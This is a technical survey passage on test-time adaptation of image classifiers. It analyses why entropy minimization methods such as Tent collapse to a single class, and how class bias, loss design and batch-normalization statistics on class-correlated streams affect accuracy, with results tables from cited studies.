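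The loss still seems to have constant answers as minima, although Chen and colleagues argue that the design rules them out. If both predictions were the same confident answer for every input, the entropy and the distance would both be zero. If these minima do remain, the design works by changing the path of the updates, and a model can avoid collapse even though its loss permits it.

### Reward and penalty within the entropy loss

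Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, look for the fault inside the entropy formula. Substituting the softmax for $\log p_c$ splits the entropy into two terms:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c z_c + \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The first term is the cluster aggregation driving factor. Minimizing it changes each score $z_k$ in proportion to $p_k\,(z_k + 1 - \sum_c p_c z_c)$, which favors classes that already have high probability. Minimizing the second term, the gradient mitigation calibrator, lowers each score in proportion to $p_k$.

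For the tissue patch with scores of 1 and 0, the aggregating term pushes the "normal" score up by 0.93 and the calibrating term pushes it down by 0.73, so the entropy gradient's net push is 0.20 upward, much smaller than either term's. The "tumor" score goes up by 0.07 and down by 0.27, a net loss of 0.20.

Ma and colleagues identify two problems with this combination. The first, reward collapse, is that the push disappears as a prediction approaches certainty. They consider this a waste because the most confident predictions are usually the most reliable. The second, easy-class bias, is a drift toward classes that are easy for the model. When they adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, entropy minimization left the model predicting some classes far more often than others. Every class is equally common in those images, so class frequencies can't explain the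 imbalance, though a bias caused by the noise could have started it.

Reward collapse is not obviously a defect, since the shrinking gradient also limits how far a confident mistake can move the model. When Ma and colleagues removed the calibrating term, accuracy on a continual ImageNet-C stream rose from 31.2% to 36.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 58.6% to 63.0% for a vision transformer. But on single corruptions, the transformer's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 48.6%. The calibrating term can therefore lower or raise accuracy, depending on the network and the stream.

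### Better clusters in the wrong place

*The Entropy Enigma* gives the most detailed record of entropy minimization over a long run. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates, using ImageNet-C and two other sets of corrupted ImageNet images. They split each run at its point of highest accuracy and compared the features entering the last layer before that point with those after it. To keep the analysis manageable, they used 16 broad categories that cover about 20% of the images.

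They clustered the features into 16 groups and used the silhouette score to measure how tight and well separated the groups were. They then paired each group's center with the average features of one category of clean ImageNet images, choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance. They call that average the shift distance.

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. While accuracy was rising, larger gains in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), and the shift distance hardly changed or sometimes shrank. The shift distance grew markedly while accuracy was falling, and its growth was negatively correlated with the change in accuracy (−0.79). Entropy minimization kept producing neater groups, but the groups eventually moved away from the positions the last layer was trained on.

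These correlations don't prove that the movement causes the errors, but they do complicate the simplest explanation of how the objective causes them, in which the features of all images converge on a single point. If that were happening, we wouldn't expect tighter and better separated groups. Accuracy can evidently start to fall well before a model gives every image the same answer.

In another experiment, the researchers adapted the model only on images that the source model had misclassified. For Gaussian noise at severity 3, this excluded 45% of the images. Over 1,000 updates, accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when they used all the images. Even when they excluded every image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

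Accuracy rose, though it should have fallen if wrong predictions always confirmed themselves. The gradient partly explains why. The full set had an average entropy of 2.84, and for an image with that entropy, descent raises every class whose probability is above about 6%. The true class can therefore rise even when it isn't the top prediction. This can't explain much of the accuracy gain when the true class is outside the top ten. In those cases, the gain more likely comes from grouping similar images together, which changes weights that the test images also use.

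### Changing the loss

If the trivial minimum causes the decline, a loss that doesn't favor a constant answer should prevent it. One way to build such a loss is to reward variety across the batch. Let $\bar{p}_c$ be the average probability of class $c$ over all inputs. The usual form subtracts the entropy of this average from the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$L = \text{average of } H(p) - H(\bar{p}), \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c$$

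If the model gives the same confident answer for every input, both terms are zero. If its predictions are confident but split evenly between two classes, the first term is zero and the second is 0.69, so the loss is −0.69. SHOT, an offline method from the same year as Tent, used a term like the second. The drawback of such a term is that it favors equal class frequencies even when the real ones are unequal.

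Ma and colleagues tested a variant that doesn't assume classes are equally frequent. For each class, the variant keeps a running average of the model's predicted probabilities over the inputs the model assigned to that class. This average replaces the input's own probabilities in the calibrating term, so a class that has been receiving a lot of probability gets a larger penalty. They also rescaled the aggregating push so that it no longer weakens for confident inputs. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-C.

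| Loss | ResNet-50, single corruptions | ResNet-50, continual | Transformer, single corruptions | Transformer, continual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 31.5 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Entropy (Tent) | 40.0 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| Rescaled push only | 43.7 | 37.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 |
| Running average only | 44.4 | 37.5 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| Both changes | 44.8 | 37.7 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Entropy with tuned terms | 41.8 | 39.0 | 56.0 | 64.1 |

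For the transformer, the running average helped far more than rescaling, as expected if the main problem were a drift toward a few classes. For the ResNet-50 on the continual stream, the two changes helped equally, although only the running average acts on class balance.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the trivial minimum is to blame. Its loss softens the probabilities in the aggregating term and adjusts the weight of the calibrating term, but it still scores each prediction separately, so a constant answer scores as well as any other. Yet this loss gave the best results on both continual streams. Ma and colleagues chose its two settings using true labels for about a fifth of the test data, so the results show what is possible with such a loss rather than what to expect in deployment.

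Another approach limits how far entropy can fall. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) describes a method that masks progressively more of the area of each image that probably contains the object. One loss moves the prediction for a more heavily masked image toward the prediction for a less masked one. The other requires the less masked image to have lower entropy by a fixed margin, and has no effect once it does. A model that gave every version the same confident answer would satisfy the first loss but not the second, because all the entropies would be equal.

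This reduced the average error on a continual ImageNet-C stream to 39.2%, from 51.0% with Tent. Han and colleagues saw no collapse on any of their test sets with both losses, while removing them led to early collapse on the two CIFAR streams. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the minimum, because masking also forces the model to use other parts of the picture, which could improve its features regardless of the entropy.

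*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) tries to keep the model's entropies distributed as they were on source data, instead of minimizing them. Before deployment, the method records the distribution of the source model's entropies on held-out source inputs. During the test stream, it estimates how the current entropies differ from that record. It gives each input a target entropy $\tilde{Z}$ that would correct the difference, then reduces $\frac{1}{2}(H - \tilde{Z})^2$, where $H$ is the input's current entropy. The model hardly changes when the distributions already match, because each target is then close to the current entropy. If the model has become too confident, the update raises its entropy.

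An example with two equally common classes shows the difference between minimizing entropy and matching it. The classes are drawn from normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier starts with the best possible boundary, at zero, and the test data have no shift. Minimizing entropy still moves the boundary until the classifier gives the same answer to every input, while matching entropy leaves the boundary almost where it was. When both classes shift by 1, matching entropy restores the lost accuracy, but minimizing it again makes the classifier give every input the same answer.

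Bar and colleagues compared the methods on single ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, with updates after every image. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50 with group normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.4 | 51.7 |
| Tent | 25.5 | 62.2 |
| EATA | 38.6 | 64.1 |
| Entropy matching | 38.9 | 67.4 |

Matching improved the ResNet-50, which Tent had made worse. But EATA, which still minimizes entropy, did almost as well on that network. Like EATA, the matching method in this test skipped uncertain inputs and gave more weight to confident ones, so the new target can't account for all of the gain. Matching also doesn't rule out every kind of collapse. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has the highest probability, so a model could label every patch "normal" and still match the source record, as long as its confidence varied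 in the usual way.

### Why training may never reach the trivial minimum

The entropy loss has a bad minimum, but training won't necessarily reach it. Any classifier that is fully confident on every input has zero entropy, whether or not its predictions are correct. Gradient descent usually moves toward a minimum near its starting point.

The collapse in Bar and colleagues' example depends on how much the classes overlap. With means of −1 and 1, 16% of each class lies on the wrong side of the best boundary, which is at zero, exactly where the combined data are densest. Inputs near the boundary have the highest entropy, so moving it away from zero lowers the average. If the classes were much further apart, the boundary would start in a gap with few inputs, and a small move in either direction would raise the average entropy. Predicting the same class for every input would still give the lowest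 entropy, but small steps would not lead there.

*The Entropy Enigma* describes a simulation in which points and cluster centers adjust to each other, a process the paper compares to entropy minimization. The points gathered into the correct classes when the centers started in good positions, but when the initial centers were displaced, the points grouped well at first and then ended up in clusters that mixed the classes.

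Tent often runs for a long time without collapsing to the trivial minimum. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues adapted a classifier of house numbers to handwritten digits, its error was 10.0% after one pass through the test data, 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. A hundred passes amount to about 7,800 updates on an entropy loss with no safeguard against collapse. *The Entropy Enigma* also cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had not declined after 100 million images.

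The same loss can also give opposite results in otherwise similar conditions. In Bar and colleagues' comparison, Tent lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 by 6 points and raised that of the transformer by more than 10. Each update used a single image, so neither network was protected by a batch. Han and colleagues show a run in which Tent collapses to one class at the third corruption, but in their main ImageNet-C comparison it beat the source model on all 15 corruptions, which they attribute to a low learning rate. Hard pseudo-labels did much worse than Tent on that stream, with errors above 93% on each of the last six corruptions, although they did better than Tent on CIFAR-100-C.

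An objective with a trivial minimum therefore makes collapse possible, but whether it happens also depends on the starting predictions, the data and the step size. In the batch of ten, the seven-to-three majority for A determined which class the model collapsed to, and a distribution shift can create such a majority before the first update.

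## Class bias that the shift creates before any update

Nielen and colleagues trace collapse to a bias in the model's predictions. The shift creates this bias before the first update, and entropy minimization then enlarges it. The table gives their figures for a ResNet-50 on data from two hospitals and on two ImageNet-C corruptions. For both hospitals, the model was trained on data from hospital 2.

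| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Where the initial bias was large, entropy minimization moved almost every prediction into one class. Before any update, the source model had classified a quarter of the foggy images as geysers, perhaps because fog looks like a geyser's steam. In hospital 4, where the initial bias was moderate, the same loss brought the predictions closer to the true class proportions. Any explanation of collapse has to account for both results.

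### How features cross a fixed boundary

The last layer of a classifier divides feature space into regions, one for each class. Tent doesn't train this layer, so the boundaries stay where source training put them while the features move. If a new stain pushes part of the tumor cluster into the "normal" region, the model classifies those patches as normal, and the two clusters may merge. Entropy minimization tightens clusters, as *The Entropy Enigma* found, whatever true classes they contain. Patches with similar features get similar gradients, so a merged cluster moves together, deeper into the "normal" region. The next update starts with fewer tumor predictions.

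The table gives a minimum for the share of tumor patches that the source model misclassified as normal before any update. In hospital 5, 50.4% of the patches were tumor, but the model predicted tumor for only 15.0%, so it must have classified at least 70% of the tumor patches as normal. For hospital 4, the same calculation gives at least 26%. Perhaps tightening a cluster pulls all its patches to whichever side of the decision boundary most of them are already on. This would correct the misclassified tumor patches if they were a minority, but spread the error to the rest if they were a majority. Two hospitals are too few to establish such a rule, especially since both percentages are minimums.

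The evidence that clusters merge is mostly visual. Nielen and colleagues show two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort the distances between groups. Their ROC-AUC scores suggest that the classes often remained distinguishable. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumor patch gets a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal patch, so it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. Over all 20 pairs of hospitals, the source model averaged 97.0% ROC-AUC but only 87.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). On average, then, tumor patches still mostly scored higher than normal ones, and many errors came from the position of the boundary. The classes could still have mixed in some pairs of hospitals.

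A displacement shared by all images' features would create this bias. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision transformer's features for 50,000 clean images with its features for the same images with severe Gaussian noise. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged −0.44. Subtracting the average displacement from every noisy image's features raised it to 0.51. Also correcting each class separately raised it only to 0.64.

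If the shift adds the same vector $\Delta$ to the features $h$ of every image, the score of class $c$ becomes

$$w_c \cdot (h + \Delta) + b_c = (w_c \cdot h + b_c) + w_c \cdot \Delta$$

Every image's score for class $c$ changes by $w_c \cdot \Delta$, which has the same effect as adding that amount to the constant $b_c$. If fog shifts features in a direction that matches the weights for "geyser", the geyser score rises for every foggy image.

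Murphy and colleagues corrected the displacement by subtracting the running average of the test features, without changing any weights. On 512 images per corruption, this raised accuracy from 32.6% to 58.2% for low contrast and from 65.8% to 71.2% for fog. For Gaussian noise, the gain was only from 57.0% to 57.7%, even though the displacement was large. A displacement does no harm if it changes all class scores equally. The gains for contrast and fog are consistent with removing a class bias, but accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm this.

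*CAMA* traces the bias in models such as CLIP to a different change in the features. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between two images' features rose from 0.79 without corruption to 0.92 with Gaussian noise. These models classify an image by comparing its features with those of the class names. The paper proves that if all image features lie close enough to one direction, every image gets the same top class, the one whose name best matches that direction.

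A second proof connects this to entropy minimization. The largest probability in a prediction with entropy $H$ is at least $e^{-H}$. If every image in a batch has the same top class $k$, the average probability of that class therefore satisfies

$$\bar{p}_k \ge e^{-L}$$

where $L$ is the average entropy. At an entropy of 0.5, class $k$ must have at least 61% of the probability, and at 0.1 at least 90%.

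The proof assumes that every image already has the same top class, so it covers only the final stage of collapse. The experiments began with less bias. In the runs where one class came to dominate CLIP's predictions, the source model classified 43.7% of images correctly across ten equally common classes, whereas always predicting one class would have given 10%. The evidence for how a partial bias grows is experimental. On six of the seven models tested, Tent assigned more than half of the images to one class under at least some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. In those cases, that class received between 61% and 96% of the images on average, depending on the model.

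### Distance from the classifier's class directions

Neural collapse, despite its name, is not a failure. Late in ordinary training, the features of each class gather around a single point, in line with the last layer's weights for that class. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, examined how a shift disturbs this arrangement. They measured the distance between an image's features and the weights of a class after scaling both to length one:

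$$d_c = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert} \right\rVert$$

On ImageNet-C, the features of misclassified images were much further from the weights of the true class than from those of the predicted class, and the gap widened as noise or snow became more severe. Chen and colleagues conclude that this misalignment is the main reason accuracy falls under a shift. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also calls misalignment a key reason.

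Part of this result follows from how a classifier works. If the class weights have similar lengths and the constants $b_c$ are small, the predicted class is the closest one, so a misclassified image must be further from its true class than from the predicted one. The widening gap is more informative because it supports the first step in Nielen and colleagues' account, in which features move relative to fixed class directions.

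The misalignment in the distances doesn't show that the model predicts some classes too often at the expense of others. If a shift made the model mistake cats for dogs, dogs for ships and ships for cats, in equal numbers, the distances could show the same misalignment, but every class would keep its correct share of the predictions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with a loss that pulls features toward the weights of the most plausible classes. Their full method reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.2% without this loss and 51.1% for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, the loss added only 1.6 points. Better alignment evidently helps, but the gains could come from less class bias or from fewer errors of every kind.

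### Giving each predicted class equal weight

Nielen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how much each image counts. They multiply its entropy by

$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat{p}(\hat{y})}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\hat{y}$ is the image's predicted class and $\hat{p}(\hat{y})$ is that class's share of recent predictions. Suppose the model calls 17 of 20 patches normal and 3 tumor. Each "normal" patch gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 0.85) = 0.59$ and each "tumor" patch $1/(2 \times 0.15) = 3.33$. The two groups then have equal total weights, $17 \times 0.59 = 10$ and $3 \times 3.33 = 10$.

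In the earlier batch of ten, where the model predicted A seven times and B three times with equal confidence, these weights would cancel the net push toward A. But because they correct only for the number of predictions, the push could return if the A predictions were more confident than the B predictions.

The weighted loss still has the same trivial minimum. If reweighting prevents collapse, the existence of that minimum can't be the whole explanation.

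The table shows average accuracy in percent, balanced for the hospital data. ImageNet-C is at the highest severity.

| Model and test data | Source model | Tent | Reweighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Transformer, hospitals | 87.0 | 87.4 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 31.4 | 32.2 | 49.7 |
| Transformer, ImageNet-C | 39.8 | 51.9 | 64.9 |

Tent's accuracy varied widely across hospital pairs, which the averages don't show. On a substantial fraction of the pairs, it fell to about 50%, the same as always giving one answer. Reweighting removed these failures. It helped less on the other medical data, and on a small set of brain scans it did slightly worse than Tent.

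On ImageNet-C fog, Tent and reweighting started with the same biased predictions. Tent concentrated its predictions on one class within a few hundred batches, while reweighting removed the bias by about batch 400.

A test with one image per batch isolates the effect of the weights. If the method keeps no record of earlier predictions, the predicted class always has a share of 100%, so every image gets the same weight and the method becomes Tent. The method's accuracy dropped to Tent's level on both data sets tested. Adding a running average of the predicted shares brought accuracy on hospital 5 back to nearly its best level, with the same images and the same shift.

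### Whether the bias causes collapse or only predicts it

A severe shift could produce a strong class bias and, separately, features too poor to adapt. The initial bias would then predict collapse without causing it. The reweighting results count against this explanation, because the outcome changed while the shift stayed the same. But reweighting acts on every update, so it would also limit a bias that arose later for another reason. The experiments show that collapse in these cases depends on frequently predicted classes having more influence, but not that the imbalance has to be there from the start.

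*CAMA* comes closer to testing the initial bias itself. Its loss combines entropy minimization with a penalty that keeps the average prediction near a target. Before adaptation, CLIP's accuracy was 61.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 24.5% on ImageNet-C. Adapting with the true class shares as the target raised it to 79.6% and 35.0%. When the target was the model's own average prediction before adaptation, which preserves the initial bias, accuracy was 68.0% and 23.4%. Preserving the bias therefore removed much of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and all of it on ImageNet-C.

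The SAR paper attributes collapse to a few inputs with very large gradients, because gradients grow sharply just before it. Nielen and colleagues tested this explanation by ranking images by the gradient each would produce in the first update, then adapting separate models on different parts of the ranking. The results were nearly the same for every part. Leaving out the images with large gradients didn't prevent collapse, and training on them did no harm where adaptation otherwise worked. They conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse. But they ranked the images using the source model, so the test doesn't rule out harm from images whose gradients become large later.

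The paper's claim that prediction bias is the "root cause" of collapse is too strong in general. In Bar and colleagues' two-class example, the classifier collapsed with no shift and no initial bias. Accuracy can also fall for a different reason. Press and colleagues constructed a two-class example in which the shift slightly rotates the data and adds noise in a direction that carries almost no information about the class. This shift does not obviously favor either class. Entropy minimization improved accuracy at first, but the classifier then relied increasingly on the noise to make confident predictions, and accuracy fell.

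### When the true classes are unequal

Reweighting gives predicted classes equal influence without requiring equal numbers of predictions. Suppose 90% of patches are normal and the model classifies every patch correctly, with equal confidence. Ordinary entropy minimization would still push toward "normal", because nine times as many patches push that way. Reweighting would cancel that push without requiring more tumor predictions. The drawback is that one false tumor prediction would count nine times as much as a correct "normal" one.

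Class-correlated streams make such mistakes more harmful. In a batch of 64 images of the same class, the model might get 60 right and assign the other 4 to one wrong class. If the class shares were computed from this batch alone, each mistake would have 15 times the weight of a correct prediction. A longer memory reduces the problem because it includes batches dominated by other classes.

Nielen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C streams in which a single class dominates each batch. With a running average over roughly the last ten batches, the transformer's accuracy was 42.2%, below Tent's 53.0%. Making the average about ten times as long raised accuracy to 56.2%. The ResNet-50 reached 38.2% with the shorter average and 46.8% with the longer one, both above Tent's 30.3%. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the predicted shares may become unreliable on such streams.

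These streams are unbalanced only for short periods, so they don't test a lasting imbalance. *CAMA*'s main results don't either, since all three of its benchmarks have equally common classes. *CAMA* estimates its target from how the source model ranks the classes on the first few batches, and this estimate worked almost exactly as well as the true class shares. But with ten or more classes, the formula limits the largest estimated share to at most about 17% more than the smallest, so the target is always nearly uniform. If one class were nine times as common as another, the penalty would still pull the model toward predicting them almost equally often.

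## Normalization statistics that follow the stream

On a class-correlated stream, a classifier with batch normalization can lose much of its accuracy in a single batch, before any of its weights change. Batch normalization rescales each image's features using statistics from the whole batch. If most of the batch belongs to one class, the statistics describe that class rather than the stream. Self-confirming labels and a flawed objective, by contrast, cause harm only through training.

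### Where the mean and variance come from

For a feature channel with value $x$, batch normalization computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the normalization statistics, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the trainable scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an image network, the mean and variance are computed over every position in every image.

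An ordinary deployed classifier uses statistics recorded during training, so an image gets the same treatment whatever arrives with it. Tent and CoTTA use the statistics of the current batch instead. A third option is a running average, which starts at the training values and moves part of the way toward each new batch:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu + m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The variance follows the same rule, and $m$ is called the momentum. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) treats all three options as values of $m$: 0 for training statistics, 1 for the current batch and 0.1 for a running average.

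Replacing the training statistics often helps because many corruptions change a feature in roughly the same way for every image. Suppose fog halves a feature and adds 3, so that $x$ becomes $0.5x+3$. The batch mean becomes $0.5\mu+3$ and the standard deviation $0.5\sigma$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the normalized value is

$$\frac{(0.5x+3)-(0.5\mu+3)}{0.5\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is what it would have been without fog. Real corruptions are less regular, so the correction is only partial.

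Two studies from 2020 established this replacement as a simple baseline. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* combined the statistics of each test batch with those from training, using the training statistics as a prior. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* found that fairly small batches are enough. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, batches larger than about 100 images hardly reduced the error in the predicted probabilities any further. Batch statistics also did better than training statistics when the data contained up to 19 kinds of corruption at once.

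### A batch with only one class

Suppose a feature averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a variance of 1 within each class. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0. The variance is 2, because the distance between the classes adds 1 to the variance within them. After normalization, class A averages $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and class B averages −0.71. If later layers assign positive values to A and negative values to B, they classify 84% of the inputs correctly.

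In a batch of A alone, the mean is 1, and subtracting it leaves class A with an average of 0, so half of the inputs now look like B. The feature still varies from image to image, but the subtraction removes the average level that identified the class. The table covers the cases in between, assuming normally distributed features.

| Share of A in the batch | Batch mean | Average of A after normalization | Average of B after normalization | A inputs that look like B |
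|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.44 | −1.03 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.17 | −1.54 | 42% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | – | 50% |

These mistakes move predictions away from the class that dominates the batch. Batch statistics can therefore cause many errors while having the opposite effect of collapse, spreading predictions over more classes than the batch contains.

Even a random batch's mean is only an estimate of the true mean. The average of $B$ independent values has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, which is $0.32\sigma$ for a batch of 10 and $0.125\sigma$ for a batch of 64. In the balanced example, $\sigma$ is 1.41, so the mean is typically off by 0.45 with a batch of 10 and 0.18 with a batch of 64. These errors matter when each class is only 1 away from the boundary, but they vary in direction from batch to batch and shrink as batches get larger. In a one-class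 stretch of the stream, a larger batch helps only if it extends far enough to include other classes.

### Errors that recur and errors that accumulate

Per-batch statistics are computed from the current batch alone, so a one-class batch can't harm a balanced one that follows it. If every batch is unrepresentative, the error recurs in every batch, but nothing carries over to make it grow.

The starting value of a running average counts for less with each batch. At a momentum of 0.1, its weight after ten batches is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Suppose the running average starts with the balanced statistics and then receives ten batches of A alone. The running mean rises from 0 to 0.65 and the running variance falls from 2 to 1.35, so class A has a normalized average of 0.30. This is better than the 0 that per-batch statistics would have given from the first of those batches. But when balanced batches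 return, the first one lowers the running mean only to 0.59, so class A's normalized average stays too low for a while. The error accumulates, but it is bounded because the running mean can't go beyond the means of the batches, and it fades away once the stream is balanced again.

Averaging over one-class batches also underestimates the variance. If batches of A alone and B alone alternate for a long time, the running mean settles near the correct value of 0, but the running variance settles at 1 instead of 2 because the variance within each batch leaves out the distance between the classes. The normalized features are then about 41% too large, which can make the predictions overconfident.

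Bad statistics from either source can have a lasting effect through the trained weights. When a batch contains only A, about half of the predictions are wrong, and Tent updates the scale and shift using a gradient computed from those predictions. Tent computes new statistics for the next batch but keeps the changes to the scale and shift.

In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) separated the two kinds of error by testing on a class-correlated stream of the 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions, without resets. With batch statistics and fixed weights, the error was 58.9% on the third corruption and 58.8% on the last. Tent used the same kind of statistics on the same images but also updated its weights, and its error rose from 53.3% on the first corruption to 98.3% on the last. Only the weight updates can explain the growing gap between the two methods.

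But that growth didn't require bad statistics from one-class batches. In Wang, Fink and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100-C, which did not group images by class, Tent also ended with an error above 90%. A class-correlated stream can also cause bad updates directly. Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with two batches of one class followed by a batch of another. Entropy minimization moves the boundary away from the class in the current batches, and by the third batch the boundary has passed the other class. This would happen even with perfect normalization, so a decline on such a stream isn't by itself evidence that the statistics are at fault.

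### Three methods for class-correlated streams

LAME, NOTE and RoTTA, published in 2022 and 2023, handle this problem differently, and comparing them helps separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of the updates.

Boudiaf and colleagues' LAME freezes the entire network and corrects only its output, one batch at a time. It looks for new class probabilities $z_i$ for each image $i$ that stay close to the network's own probabilities $q_i$ but agree with those of images that have similar features. It repeats the update

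$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

for every class $k$ until the values settle. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for near neighbors and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "cat", while three neighbors each have 0.9 for "dog". One update raises the image's probability of "dog" to 0.90. In a batch with few classes, neighbors usually do share a class, so the ordering that ruins batch statistics makes this correction more reliable.

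Each method was tuned on 12 validation scenarios, and its accuracy was averaged over seven test scenarios, including two sets of video frames. A ResNet-50 got 52.1% right without adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. With another publicly available ResNet-50 and the same settings, accuracy was 28.5% with Tent and 57.7% with LAME. On shuffled streams where all classes were equally common, LAME gave no noticeable benefit. LAME stores nothing between batches, so it can't accumulate errors or learn from the stream.

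*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) kept adaptation but removed most of its dependence on the current batch. Its normalization layer compares each image's statistics with the stored ones. If an image's channel mean is within four standard errors of the stored mean, the layer uses the stored mean. Otherwise, it shifts the mean by only the excess. For a channel with a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 positions, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ and the tolerance is 0.5. An image mean of 0.3 leaves the mean at 0, while an image mean of 2 moves it to 1.5. The layer therefore preserves small differences, which may identify the class, and removes most of a large one, which is more likely to come from corruption.

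NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 images. When the memory is full, a new image usually replaces one from the most frequently predicted class, so the memory stays roughly balanced across predicted classes. NOTE uses this memory, instead of the latest batch, to update its stored statistics and its scale and shift parameters. The table gives the percent error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

| Method | Class-correlated stream | Shuffled stream |
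|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Batch statistics, fixed weights | 73.4 | 21.6 |
| Running average, fixed weights | 63.6 | 21.7 |
| Tent | 76.4 | 18.8 |
| LAME | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| NOTE's normalization layer, no updates | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Balanced memory with ordinary batch normalization | 27.5 | 25.8 |
| NOTE | 21.1 | 20.1 |

Normalization explains nearly all of the added error on the class-correlated stream. Switching the source model to batch statistics raised its error by 31 points, and Tent's weight updates added only 3 more. NOTE's normalization layer alone gave the same error on both streams because it normalizes each image without using others from the stream.

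The effect was much smaller when the data had more classes. On CIFAR-100-C, batch statistics lowered the source model's error from 66.6% to 65.0% even on the class-correlated stream, though a running average did far better at 49.6%. The effect was larger again on real driving video altered to show rain, where batch statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%, while NOTE lowered it to 10.9%.

Yuan and colleagues argued that NOTE did not account for corruptions that change over time. When they ran it continually on CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. Robust normalization and a memory balanced by predicted class evidently didn't prevent errors from building up in the weights.

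Their own method, RoTTA, also uses a balanced memory of 64 images, but gives priority to recent images and those with confident predictions. A running average over this memory, with a momentum of 0.05, supplies the normalization statistics. An EMA teacher supplies the training targets, and older images count for less in training. They replaced one part at a time with its usual alternative. The table gives the error in percent on class-correlated streams, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

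| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics, fixed weights | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA without the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with entropy minimization instead of the teacher | 78.2 | 95.0 |

Bad statistics and bad updates can each ruin a model on their own. With batch statistics, RoTTA did about as badly as a network whose weights never changed. A teacher and a balanced memory can't make up for features that the network has normalized wrongly. In the last row, the statistics came from a balanced memory, but the model minimized entropy. Its average error of 95.0% on 100 classes is close to guessing, and nearly twice the error with batch statistics alone.

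RoTTA's own success didn't last on Hoang and colleagues' repeated streams.

### Collapse without batch statistics

A more direct test uses networks without batch statistics. Layer normalization, like group normalization, works within a single image, but it computes one mean and variance over all the image's features instead of a separate pair for each group of channels.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the three kinds of normalization in conditions that make batch statistics unreliable. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, before adaptation and with Tent.

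| Network | Source model | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, one image per batch | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Transformer, layer normalization | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

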